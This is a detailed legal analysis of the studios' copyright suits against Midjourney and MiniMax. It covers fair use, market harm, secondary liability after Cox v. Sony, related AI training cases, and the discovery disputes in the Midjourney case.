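Midjourney says the studios' frames are a small fraction of its training set, but that is the wrong comparison for the third fair use factor. Under the Copyright Act, the factor is how much of the studios' work Midjourney took. Judge Learned Hand made the same point in a 1936 ruling against MGM, writing that a plagiarist can't excuse the copying by showing how much of the new work is original.

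Midjourney would do better to argue that each frame is a small part of a film. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames, so 1,000 of them would be about 0.6%. But one clear frame can show Darth Vader's whole costume, and the studios claim copyright in the character as well as the film. The argument also wouldn't cover any posters Midjourney copied, because each poster is an entire work.

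Copying an entire work can still be fair use if the purpose requires it, as courts held in the search engine cases. Midjourney says its models needed billions of images. The studios could answer that a model can learn what a helmet looks like without being trained on Darth Vader's. But a model trained on no famous characters couldn't draw them for a parody.

Judges also consider how much of the copied material reaches the public. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw headnotes to train AI legal search competitor* explained that the trial judge in the legal search case decided the third fair use factor for the AI company because its users never saw the text it had copied. Midjourney's users do see the characters, so the same reasoning would favour the studios.

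### Harm to the studios' market

Midjourney says the studios have identified no harm. The other San Francisco ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta*, shows why the studios will need evidence of harm. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria called the training "highly transformative". Alsup had said so in stronger terms two days earlier, but the two judges disagreed about market harm.

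Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied a sentence. He expected this theory, now known as market dilution, to defeat fair use in many cases. Alsup had dismissed the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Meta won before Chhabria because the authors had barely raised the argument and had offered no useful evidence for it. He stressed that his ruling covered only those thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled after the September 2026 appeals ruling.

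The market dilution argument may help Disney and Universal less than it would help an unknown illustrator. Judge Chhabria doubted that AI-written books would take many sales from famous authors, because their readers want books by those authors in particular. By the same reasoning, large numbers of generic AI-generated cartoons probably won't stop families from paying to see Universal's Minions.

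The studios have a more direct argument that was not available to the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*. Meta's experts could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract the text, whereas Midjourney produces a recognisable Homer Simpson from a three-word prompt. The studios sell licences to put their characters on posters, clothes and phone cases, and a Midjourney subscriber can now make pictures for these products without paying the studios. Someone who makes a joke picture of Homer might never have bought a licensed one, so the studios would need sales figures, surveys or examples of businesses that used Midjourney instead of taking a licence. But judges also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant does, and unlimited unlicensed pictures of Homer would make a licence worth less.

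Video increases the risk, because a generator that makes longer and better clips comes closer to the studios' main product.

The studios could also claim as a loss the fees Midjourney should have paid to train on their films. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such fees. The objection is that the argument is circular, since a company owes a fee only if its use is not fair. The trial judge in the legal search case counted a potential market for training data, and the studios' recent licensing deals with AI companies may make that market easier to prove.

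*Kadrey* has continued on other claims. *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Chhabria let the authors allege that Meta had helped other people infringe, because the BitTorrent software it used to download the books also uploads them.

### The appeals ruling against ROSS

The first US appeals court to decide whether training AI can be fair use ruled against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database of court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each decision. ROSS wanted to build a rival that answered questions in plain English. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing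 a legal question with passages from court decisions, and the contractor based thousands of the questions on headnotes. ROSS then used the memos to train its search tool. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used Westlaw's headnotes for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to ROSS.

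The ROSS ruling helps the studios because it means training can fail the fair use test even if no output infringes, at least when the finished product competes with the copied work. ROSS lost even though its users never received a headnote, only passages from court decisions that anyone may copy.

Midjourney could distinguish the case in two ways. First, it doesn't make feature films, and the studios don't sell a general image generator, so they compete less directly than ROSS and Westlaw did. MiniMax would find this harder to argue after advertising a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Second, ROSS's tool was not generative. Montgomery-Reeves noted that it created no new expression. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) quotes the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, as writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today". The appeals court "went out of its way"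 to make the same point, in the words of Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expected other courts to almost immediately test how far its reasoning extends.

The distinction helps Midjourney when its generator makes original pictures, such as a new landscape, because ROSS never offered new expression of that kind. It helps much less with pictures of the studios' characters, because the generator can also reproduce someone else's expression, which ROSS's tool did not do.

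Madigan (2026) gave the copyright owners' view of the decision in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. On the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use. But the Third Circuit had accepted a fair use argument in April, when it refused to stop the company UpCodes from using copyrighted technical standards. AI companies welcomed that ruling, although Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, cautioned that it might not transfer easily to AI. Neither decision binds the Los Angeles judges, who must follow the Ninth Circuit.

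### The music publishers' case against Anthropic

A case about song lyrics may soon provide a closer comparison than *Bartz* or *Kadrey*, because it involves both training and outputs that allegedly copy the plaintiffs' works. In March 2026 Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's answers, and that neither was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling in April. It argues, much as Midjourney does, that training is fair use and that users cause any lyrics that appear in the outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

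Lee has given both sides some encouragement. At a hearing on 21 October, she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She evidently thinks she has to consider the outputs. If she finds the training fair but some of the outputs infringing, Midjourney could cite her ruling to defend the training of its models, and the studios could cite it to challenge the images those models generate.

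### The other suits against image generators

Two older suits could produce the first ruling on fair use for an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, in both London and the United States in 2023. The London judgment of November 2025 did not settle anything comparable to fair use, because British law has no such general defence and Getty had already dropped its claim over training. The court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy, and Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that reproduced its watermarks. Midjourney can cite the court's statement that models don't store pictures, but the court was applying a differently worded statute.

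Getty's American suit is now before Judge Trina Thompson in California. In April 2026 she let most of it proceed, including the central copyright claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). She dismissed one claim about copyright management information, such as credits and watermarks, but let Getty amend it. Like Judge Blumenfeld in the MiniMax case, she ruled only on whether the complaint was sufficient. Getty alleges that Stability AI trained on millions of its photographs and that the model produces modified versions of them. Because Getty's business is licensing pictures, it may have an easier time than the studios showing that generated pictures replace what it sells.

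Midjourney is also a defendant in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists filed in January 2023 against Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt. They added Runway that November. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the copyright claims go forward, including a theory that the models contain copies or protected elements of the artists' work, as IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* described. The artists complain mostly about pictures that imitate their style. Copyright doesn't protect style, so their case depends more on training than the studios' does.

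Judge Orrick has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice in 2026. Motions are now due on 17 June 2027, and he will hear them on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. In Los Angeles, the studios and Midjourney both proposed earlier deadlines for summary judgment motions, so their case could reach fair use first if the dispute over training data doesn't delay it. The MiniMax case is less likely to reach it first, because its judge may have to decide beforehand whether US law covers training done in China.

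Newer suits are at an earlier stage. In one, the car photography company Evox Productions alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

If *Andersen* is decided first, a win for Midjourney would not bind the studios, because they are not parties to that case. They could still present their own evidence about characters and lost licences. If Midjourney lost, the studios could ask Judge Kronstadt to stop it from arguing the same points again. He would have discretion to refuse, and Midjourney could reply that the points were not the same because fair use depends on the particular works and markets.

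## When an AI company is liable for what its users generate

If a court decides that subscribers make the infringing pictures themselves, the studios can still win by proving that Midjourney or MiniMax is liable for its subscribers' infringement. The Supreme Court made that harder on 25 March 2026, when it held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* that a company must intend its service to be used for infringement. Serving customers it knows are infringing is not enough. Two months later, Judge Blumenfeld found enough signs of that intent in MiniMax's advertisements to let the studios' claim continue. Midjourney says it encouraged no one to infringe, and has asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the same kind of claim.

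### Contributory and vicarious liability

A company is contributorily liable if it intends its service to be used for infringement and a customer then infringes, whether or not the company profits from the infringement or can control the customer. It is vicariously liable if it profits directly from a customer's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise that customer, even if it neither intended nor knew about the infringement.

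*Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) illustrates the difference between vicarious and contributory liability. In 1991, sheriff's officers seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings from sellers who rented stalls at Cherry Auction's flea market in Fresno, California. The Ninth Circuit held that Cherry Auction could be vicariously liable because it could evict any seller and earned admission and parking fees from shoppers who came for cheap recordings. Vicarious liability didn't require it to know about the recordings. The court also allowed a contributory claim because Cherry Auction knew about the sales and supplied the stalls. After *Cox*, that probably wouldn't be enough, and the operator would also have to do something like advertise the market as a place to buy pirated tapes.

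An AI company can be liable for contributory or vicarious infringement only if a customer infringed. In 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed music publishers' contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She allowed them to amend the claims. The studios need pictures made by real subscribers. The samples their own lawyers requested don't show that a customer infringed, because the lawyers had the studios' permission.

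Midjourney can also argue that some of those subscribers did not infringe copyright. A parent who makes one picture of Yoda for a child's birthday card might have a fair use defence, and in that case Midjourney would have no infringement to be liable for. The studios have a stronger claim where subscribers sold their pictures or posted them to promote something.

### From the Betamax to file sharing

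Disney and Universal lost the case that first limited this kind of claim. They sued Sony for contributory infringement after it introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, as Brooklyn Law School noted. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. The majority held that recording a programme to watch it later was fair use, so the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" and Sony was not liable for selling it, even though some buyers would make illegal copies.

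The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for film and music companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files from one another's computers. The software had lawful uses, but Grokster and StreamCast tried to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that had lost in court. They also built no filters to reduce infringement, and they earned more from advertising as more people used the software. The Court held that a company that promotes its product as a tool for infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product has lawful uses.

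### The ruling in *Cox*

Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file sharing. Over roughly two years, the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address where it had detected infringement. Cox responded to repeated notices about a subscriber with warnings, then temporary suspensions, and could cut the subscriber off permanently after 13 notices.

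The two sides disagreed about how seriously Cox had tried to stop infringement. The music companies pointed out that it had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 a work.

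The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, rejected the vicarious claim because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld the contributory claim, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough to make you liable. The Supreme Court agreed to review only the contributory claim.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). He held that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

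1. The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster and StreamCast did.
2. The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. Its contracts forbade infringement and it sent warnings, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

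Thomas gave two main reasons why knowledge is not enough. First, the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so he was "loath to expand" the forms of liability that earlier cases had recognised. Second, the Court had said since 1911 that a seller's knowledge of what a buyer will do is insufficient, and it had added in *Grokster* that failing to prevent infringement is also not enough on its own.

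Lower courts had followed a broader rule, under which someone who knows of an infringement and "materially contributes" to it can be liable (Morgan Lewis, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Appeals courts had used that test for over 50 years, and the Supreme Court majority seemingly rejected it, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit had its own version for online services, which could be liable if they knew that specific infringing material was available through their systems and did not take simple measures to stop it.

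Disney and Universal sued Midjourney while that rule was in force, and much of their complaint fits it. They wrote to Midjourney about their characters, identified filters as a simple measure it could take, and alleged that it did nothing. Before *Cox*, those allegations might have been enough to support the contributory infringement claim.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She gave the example of a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sign him up without risking liability. Sotomayor would have kept aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. Under that approach, a court can sometimes infer intent if the provider was practically certain that a particular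 customer would infringe.

A generator company would do worse under her approach than Cox did. Cox knew only which account an infringement came from, and a whole household or coffee shop might share it. Midjourney receives the words "Yoda with lightsaber" before it makes the picture. But only two justices took her view, and the majority's rule has no exception for companies that know more about their customers.

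### MiniMax's advertisements

Nanonoble argued that the contributory infringement claim failed under *Cox* because it had neither tailored its service to infringement nor induced anyone to infringe, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v. MiniMax*. The studios replied by citing examples that ordinary users had posted online and MiniMax's refusal to filter the studios' characters.

The studios alleged that MiniMax trained its model on their characters and then used those characters to advertise what the model could do. Loeb & Loeb report that Blumenfeld considered this targeted advertising an affirmative step to induce infringement, which was enough to state a contributory claim.

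The advertisements appeared on TikTok, WeChat and Instagram, and MiniMax also had "paid partnerships" with Instagram users who showed off Hailuo AI with pictures of the characters. According to Kastner and colleagues, MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". Those tutorials may be the studios' best evidence, because they show viewers how to make the infringing video, while an advertisement featuring Spider-Man could be a general demonstration of picture quality. Disney owns Spider-Man and Warner Bros. Discovery owns Supergirl, so MiniMax could hardly have thought that either studio had approved the scene.

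In *Cox*, the Supreme Court cited a similar case, *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). A film company had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold copies to exhibitors. The exhibitors showed it to the public, but the film company was liable because it had advertised the film for that use.

MiniMax could still argue that the Instagram users chose the characters without its approval, or that the advertisements reached few Americans. The terms of use for Hailuo AI also forbid infringing prompts, much as Cox's contracts forbade infringement, but that clause won't help MiniMax much if its paid tutorials taught subscribers to write such prompts.

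### Midjourney's motion

Midjourney filed its motion in July 2026. It argued that an online service is not liable just because some users use it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney also denied that anything showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios' searches of Midjourney's public gallery seem to contradict the denial about displaying copyrighted material.

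The studios opposed the motion in August. They said their complaints were "replete with allegations" that Midjourney intended to facilitate infringement, and that the motion did not address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). They also argued that Midjourney had misread *Cox* and that the decision still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, as Law360 reported in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

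Later that month Midjourney replied that the studios had pieced together unsupported conclusions, unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties. It said none of this was the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The point about third parties is fair if the studios rely on Reddit users who shared their prompts, since Midjourney didn't pay them. MiniMax can't make the same argument about its partners, because it paid them.

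PayAuthors reported that Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October. *Disney v. Midjourney*, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's running list of developments in the case, showed no ruling in early December.

| | MiniMax | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Stanley Blumenfeld | John Kronstadt |
| Motion | To dismiss the suit | For judgment on the contributory claim |
| Alleged acts that could show encouragement | Advertisements with the characters, paid Instagram partnerships, sponsored tutorials | A public gallery that shows prompts, a video stream, the removal of a filter |
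| Company's argument | The service has lawful uses and the company induced no one | The studios allege no affirmative encouragement |
| Studios' answer | Users infringed in practice, and MiniMax refused to filter the characters | The complaints allege intent, and the motion ignores vicarious liability |
| Result | The claim continues | No ruling reported by early December 2026 |

The studios' complaints against Midjourney contain nothing as direct as the Spider-Man tutorial, so Kronstadt could rule for Midjourney without disagreeing with Blumenfeld. He could also let the studios amend their complaints, especially since the Supreme Court changed the rule after they filed. They may now have evidence from discovery to add.

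### How other courts have applied *Cox*

OpenAI used *Cox* to defeat a contributory infringement claim before Midjourney tried to do the same. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* describes Midjourney's motion as following "OpenAI's successful strategy". The claim against OpenAI probably failed because it depended on knowledge. In April 2025, a New York judge had let newspapers sue OpenAI for contributory infringement because they had plausibly alleged that it knew, or had reason to know, that ChatGPT users were infringing. After *Cox*, such a claim also needs evidence that the company encouraged infringement.

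The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, in which authors brought a claim over a toolkit that companies use to build language models. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, since it has many lawful uses. But the claim targeted a small part of the toolkit, scripts that allegedly existed to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. On 5 May 2026 the judge rejected NVIDIA's motion, finding it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use. That would make them a service tailored to infringement, the second of the two routes to liability in *Cox*.

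The rulings on X, formerly Twitter, and on Meta's music libraries bear on the arguments about warnings and galleries, though they don't concern AI. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer said the company had ignored more than 100 takedown notices he sent. Six days after *Cox*, a judge of the Los Angeles court that is hearing the studios' cases let his claims proceed. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* because the defendant there had at least tried to discourage infringement. In a separate suit by music companies, X Corp. (2026) argues that neither a failure to stop infringement nor the general features of its platform can count as inducement.

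The publisher of many of Eminem's songs sued Meta over the searchable music libraries on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which include categories such as "For You" and "Trending". The judge let the direct infringement claim proceed but dismissed the contributory one, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The judge found that the publisher had not plausibly alleged that any user infringed its songs with Meta's tools, and that encouraging people to use features with substantial lawful uses does not amount to encouraging them to infringe.

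The AI cases against Meta mostly concern how the company itself collected training data. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Lee refused to dismiss a suit by two film companies, which allege that Meta downloaded their films with BitTorrent to train its models. The writers suing Meta in *Kadrey* make a related claim about BitTorrent uploads. The studios can't easily use either case to argue that Midjourney is liable for what its users generate, because neither concerns what users do with a finished generator.

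### What would show that a generator company intended infringement

The studios are unlikely to prove that a general image generator is tailored to infringement, because a service that draws landscapes, logos and invented people has substantial lawful uses. Judge Orrick accepted a similar idea before *Cox*, in August 2024, when he let artists claim that Stability AI and Runway had induced infringement, as Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) reports. He thought it plausible that Stable Diffusion facilitated infringement by design, because its makers had built it largely from copyrighted pictures. But under *Cox* a product with substantial lawful uses isn't tailored to infringement, even if its maker built it from copyrighted works.

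The studios could try the NVIDIA approach and challenge one feature instead of the whole service. A ready-made "Spider-Man" template, or a model trained further on pictures of the Simpsons, might have few lawful uses even if the rest of the service has many. Midjourney is not known to offer either.

That leaves inducement, for which advertising is the clearest evidence, as it was in MiniMax's case. But the advertisement has to promote infringement. A picture of Groot beside a "try it now" button refers to a Disney character, while "Make any character you can imagine" could refer to original ones. Private evidence can matter as much as advertising. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) lists product design, internal communications and marketing as places where copyright owners may still look for evidence of intent. In *Grokster*, the justices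 counted advertisements that StreamCast had drafted but might never have published, because the drafts revealed its purpose. If the studios found an email in which a Midjourney employee said that subscribers were joining to make Marvel characters and proposed making those characters easier to generate, it could strengthen their claim considerably.

Midjourney's gallery is harder to classify. Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future?* (2025) describes the "Explore" page as a selection of users' images that Midjourney uses to showcase its service. If employees pick the images, a page that displays Iron Man with the prompt that produced him is close to an advertisement that includes instructions for making the image. If software picks them by popularity, Midjourney can compare the page to Meta's "Trending" category, which didn't amount to encouragement in the Eminem case. Midjourney TV raises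 the same issue. The studios will need Midjourney's records to show who or what selects the images.

Missing safeguards can't establish intent by themselves, under a footnote in *Grokster* that *Cox* repeats. They can support other evidence, and the lack of filters counted against Grokster because it had also courted Napster's users. Warner Bros. Discovery has a better argument than Disney and Universal because it alleges that Midjourney had a filter and removed it. Removing a filter and telling subscribers to expect "fewer blocked jobs" are specific acts, as *Cox* requires. Midjourney could answer that the filter had also blocked many lawful pictures, and that it wanted to stop annoying the people who made them.

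Ignored warnings are probably the weakest evidence of intent now. Cox received more than 163,000 notices and still won, while Disney and Universal sent Midjourney one letter each. The studios could cite *Grecco*, since Midjourney allegedly did nothing about the characters after the letters, whereas Cox had a system of warnings. But *Grecco* is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge plus inaction is not enough, and another judge reached the opposite result. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes that judge's ruling that eBay did not induce infringement by knowingly leaving up listings for karaoke machines that allegedly contained copyrighted songs. The letters to Midjourney remain useful mainly as evidence of willfulness.

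### Why the vicarious claim may matter more

*Cox* did not change the rules on vicarious liability. Under those rules, the studios have to prove that Midjourney had control over the infringement and a direct financial benefit from it, but not that it wanted anyone to infringe.

The studios should find control easier to prove. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they rely on Midjourney's ability to leave works out of its training data and to control subscribers' prompts. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Google on this point because Google couldn't remove pictures from other people's websites. Midjourney's pictures come from its own service, which already blocks some prompts, though the company says it can't police all its users.

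A company that gives its model away has more protection. Anderson, in a 2025 NYU law journal article, argued that the Betamax rule may shield AI developers only if they have no continuing relationship with their users and do nothing else to show an intent to induce infringement. A developer can't supervise a model that people run on their own computers, just as Sony couldn't supervise a Betamax after selling it. Midjourney and MiniMax sell subscriptions, so they have a continuing relationship with every customer. Anderson noted that a drawback of this rule is that developers may need such a relationship to deliver improvements to their systems.

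Financial benefit will be harder to prove. Under Ninth Circuit law, the infringement must attract customers, although it need not be the main attraction. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews*, the court also required a link between the company's profits and the plaintiff's own works. According to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, Disney and Universal allege that infringing outputs are a key draw and drive Midjourney's revenue. Midjourney can respond that subscribers pay the same fee whether or not they generate the studios' characters. That argument helped Cox in the appeals court, and the publisher in the Eminem case lost its vicarious claim because Meta's advertising and subscription income could have come from many other sources.

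A generator's revenue is easier to connect to infringement than an internet provider's, because the generator's customers pay specifically to make images or videos. A Hailuo AI subscriber who makes many Spider-Man videos presumably has to buy more credits. Midjourney's prompt records could show how many subscribers made little besides pictures of the studios' characters and kept paying.

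## How the Midjourney case has progressed and what evidence each side must hand over

The studios have secured access to more evidence than Midjourney has. In August 2026, Midjourney accepted a plan for sampling its subscribers' prompts and pictures, and in September it agreed to give the studios a full copy of the data it used to train its recent models. In June, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin had limited the evidence Midjourney can get from the studios mainly to documents about AI-made material intended for consumers. Midjourney has asked Judge Kronstadt to overturn that ruling.

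### Consolidation and schedule

The Warner Bros. Discovery suit first went to Judge Percy Anderson. He recused himself on 18 September 2025, three days after the notice of his assignment, and the case passed to Kronstadt, who already had the Disney and Universal suit. According to the docket on PacerMonitor, Kronstadt approved the two sides' request on 4 November 2025 to combine the suits "for all purposes, including trial", so a single jury can hear all three studios' claims.

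Midjourney agreed to this with reservations. In their joint report, Disney, Universal and Midjourney set out a long disagreement about what combining the suits should mean. Midjourney said it had only a few dozen employees, and that a third studio would add at least 50% to the evidence it had to gather, while all the studios would be asking it for much the same documents. The usual rules would have let the twelve plaintiffs send Midjourney 300 written questions. The studios offered to limit themselves to 75, and Midjourney proposed 40. The two sides did agree that Midjourney could question 20 of the studios' witnesses under oath and the studios 10 of Midjourney's, plus five outsiders each. They could not agree on dates:

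| Deadline | Studios' proposal | Midjourney's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| End of discovery, apart from experts | 17 August 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| First expert reports | 14 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| End of expert discovery | 23 November 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Last day to file motions | 21 December 2026 | 29 March 2027 |

Both sides expected the trial to take 14 court days, and no trial date appears to be public. The studios had proposed that discovery end on 17 August 2026, but on that day Kronstadt was still hearing arguments about what they had to disclose. Their timetable was probably too optimistic, and a trial before the middle of 2027 looks unlikely.

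The studios also wanted to keep adding works to their lists until three months before the end of discovery, because only Midjourney's databases could show what else it had copied. Midjourney wanted the lists closed in January 2026 to give itself time to investigate who owned each work. The deadline mattered because up to $150,000 was at stake for each work. A related dispute over which characters the case covers was still open in August.

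The two sides had to report on their mediation by 21 August and return to court ten days later, according to the comics news site Graphic Policy. Neither has announced a settlement. As of early December, Kronstadt had apparently not ruled on Midjourney's motion against the contributory infringement claim or on its challenge to Richlin's ruling.

### The studios' own use of AI

Midjourney has argued since its first answer that the studios use the technology they are suing over. It said "many dozens" of its subscribers had email addresses connected to Disney and Universal, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025), and cited Disney chief executive Bob Iger's praise of AI. In the joint report, it added that visual effects companies had used Midjourney on the studios' behalf. It also said it had reason to believe the studios had developed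 or used other generators trained on publicly available pictures.

In 2026 Midjourney asked Richlin to make the studios hand over evidence that would prove or disprove this. It requested their business plans for AI, research reports, training datasets, model weights (the numerical settings of a finished model) and board presentations, according to Hiru News' *Midjourney demands studios reveal AI use in legal battle* (2026), a reprint of a *Variety* report. Richlin denied most of the request on 15 June. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains his reasons in detail in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn't* (2026).

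Midjourney's main fair use argument was that if the studios were building image generators with the same methods and the same kind of data, they were conceding that such models produce something new and useful, and its own training was therefore transformative. Richlin answered that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the plaintiff's work, not on what the plaintiff does in its own business. He cited the *Warhol* decision, under which the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, and two New York rulings. In the earlier ruling, described by SDNY Blog, a magistrate judge refused to let Microsoft and OpenAI investigate how *The New York Times* used AI. Tushnet was not convinced by the *Warhol* citation, because a studio that trained an image generator would have the same purpose as Midjourney.

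Midjourney also relied on industry custom. In *Wall Data v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2006), the Ninth Circuit wrote that fair use is appropriate where a reasonable copyright owner would have consented, and that custom can help show this. Midjourney argued that if even Hollywood studios train on other people's pictures without asking, the industry must regard the practice as acceptable. Richlin accepted that custom can matter in some cases, but he treated the *Wall Data* passage as a non-binding side remark and said courts consistently reject "everybody else is doing it" as a defence. The argument is also weak because a studio that scraped other people's photographs would not thereby have shown that it would consent to others copying its own work.

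The last argument was unclean hands, a doctrine that lets a court refuse relief to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. Judges seldom accept the defence, which requires serious misconduct that is directly related to the claim and injured the defendant personally. A studio that trained an in-house model on other people's photographs may have wronged the photographers, but it is hard to see how that injured Midjourney.

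Richlin did order the studios to disclose some material, mostly because it bears on market harm. They must produce documents showing:

- their plans, research and approvals for generative AI intended for consumers;
- when they approved using AI to make pictures or videos for consumers that feature the works in the case;
- how they developed or trained any AI for that purpose, or considered doing so, including its datasets, data sources or model weights.

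The dividing line seems to be whether the public is meant to see the result. An AI-generated shot of Spider-Man in a finished film would count as consumer-facing, but a storyboard that never leaves the studio would not. Richlin reasoned that material for consumers belongs to the market Midjourney may be harming, while purely internal tools reveal little about that market and would be a burden to document.

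These documents could help the studios more than Midjourney. If Disney was far along in planning a service that let fans make their own pictures of Darth Vader, it could point to a specific business that Midjourney was undercutting. If the studios had no such plans, Midjourney would have a better case that they had lost nothing.

### Midjourney's request for review

Midjourney asked Kronstadt on 29 June to overturn the ruling, according to Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026). It argued that training a model on unlicensed pictures would be equally good evidence of an industry custom whether the model was for storyboards or a consumer product. It also argued that there was no basis for separating public uses from internal ones, according to Mealey's *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026). Midjourney added that judges should hesitate to exclude evidence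 early because the law on fair use and generative AI is unsettled.

The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called Midjourney's original request a "fishing expedition". He wrote that the studios were not trying to stop AI or even close Midjourney, only to stop it from copying their films and characters. That is a sensible answer on relevance, but it does not address the charge of inconsistency. If the studios object only to copying without permission, Midjourney can still ask whether they do it too.

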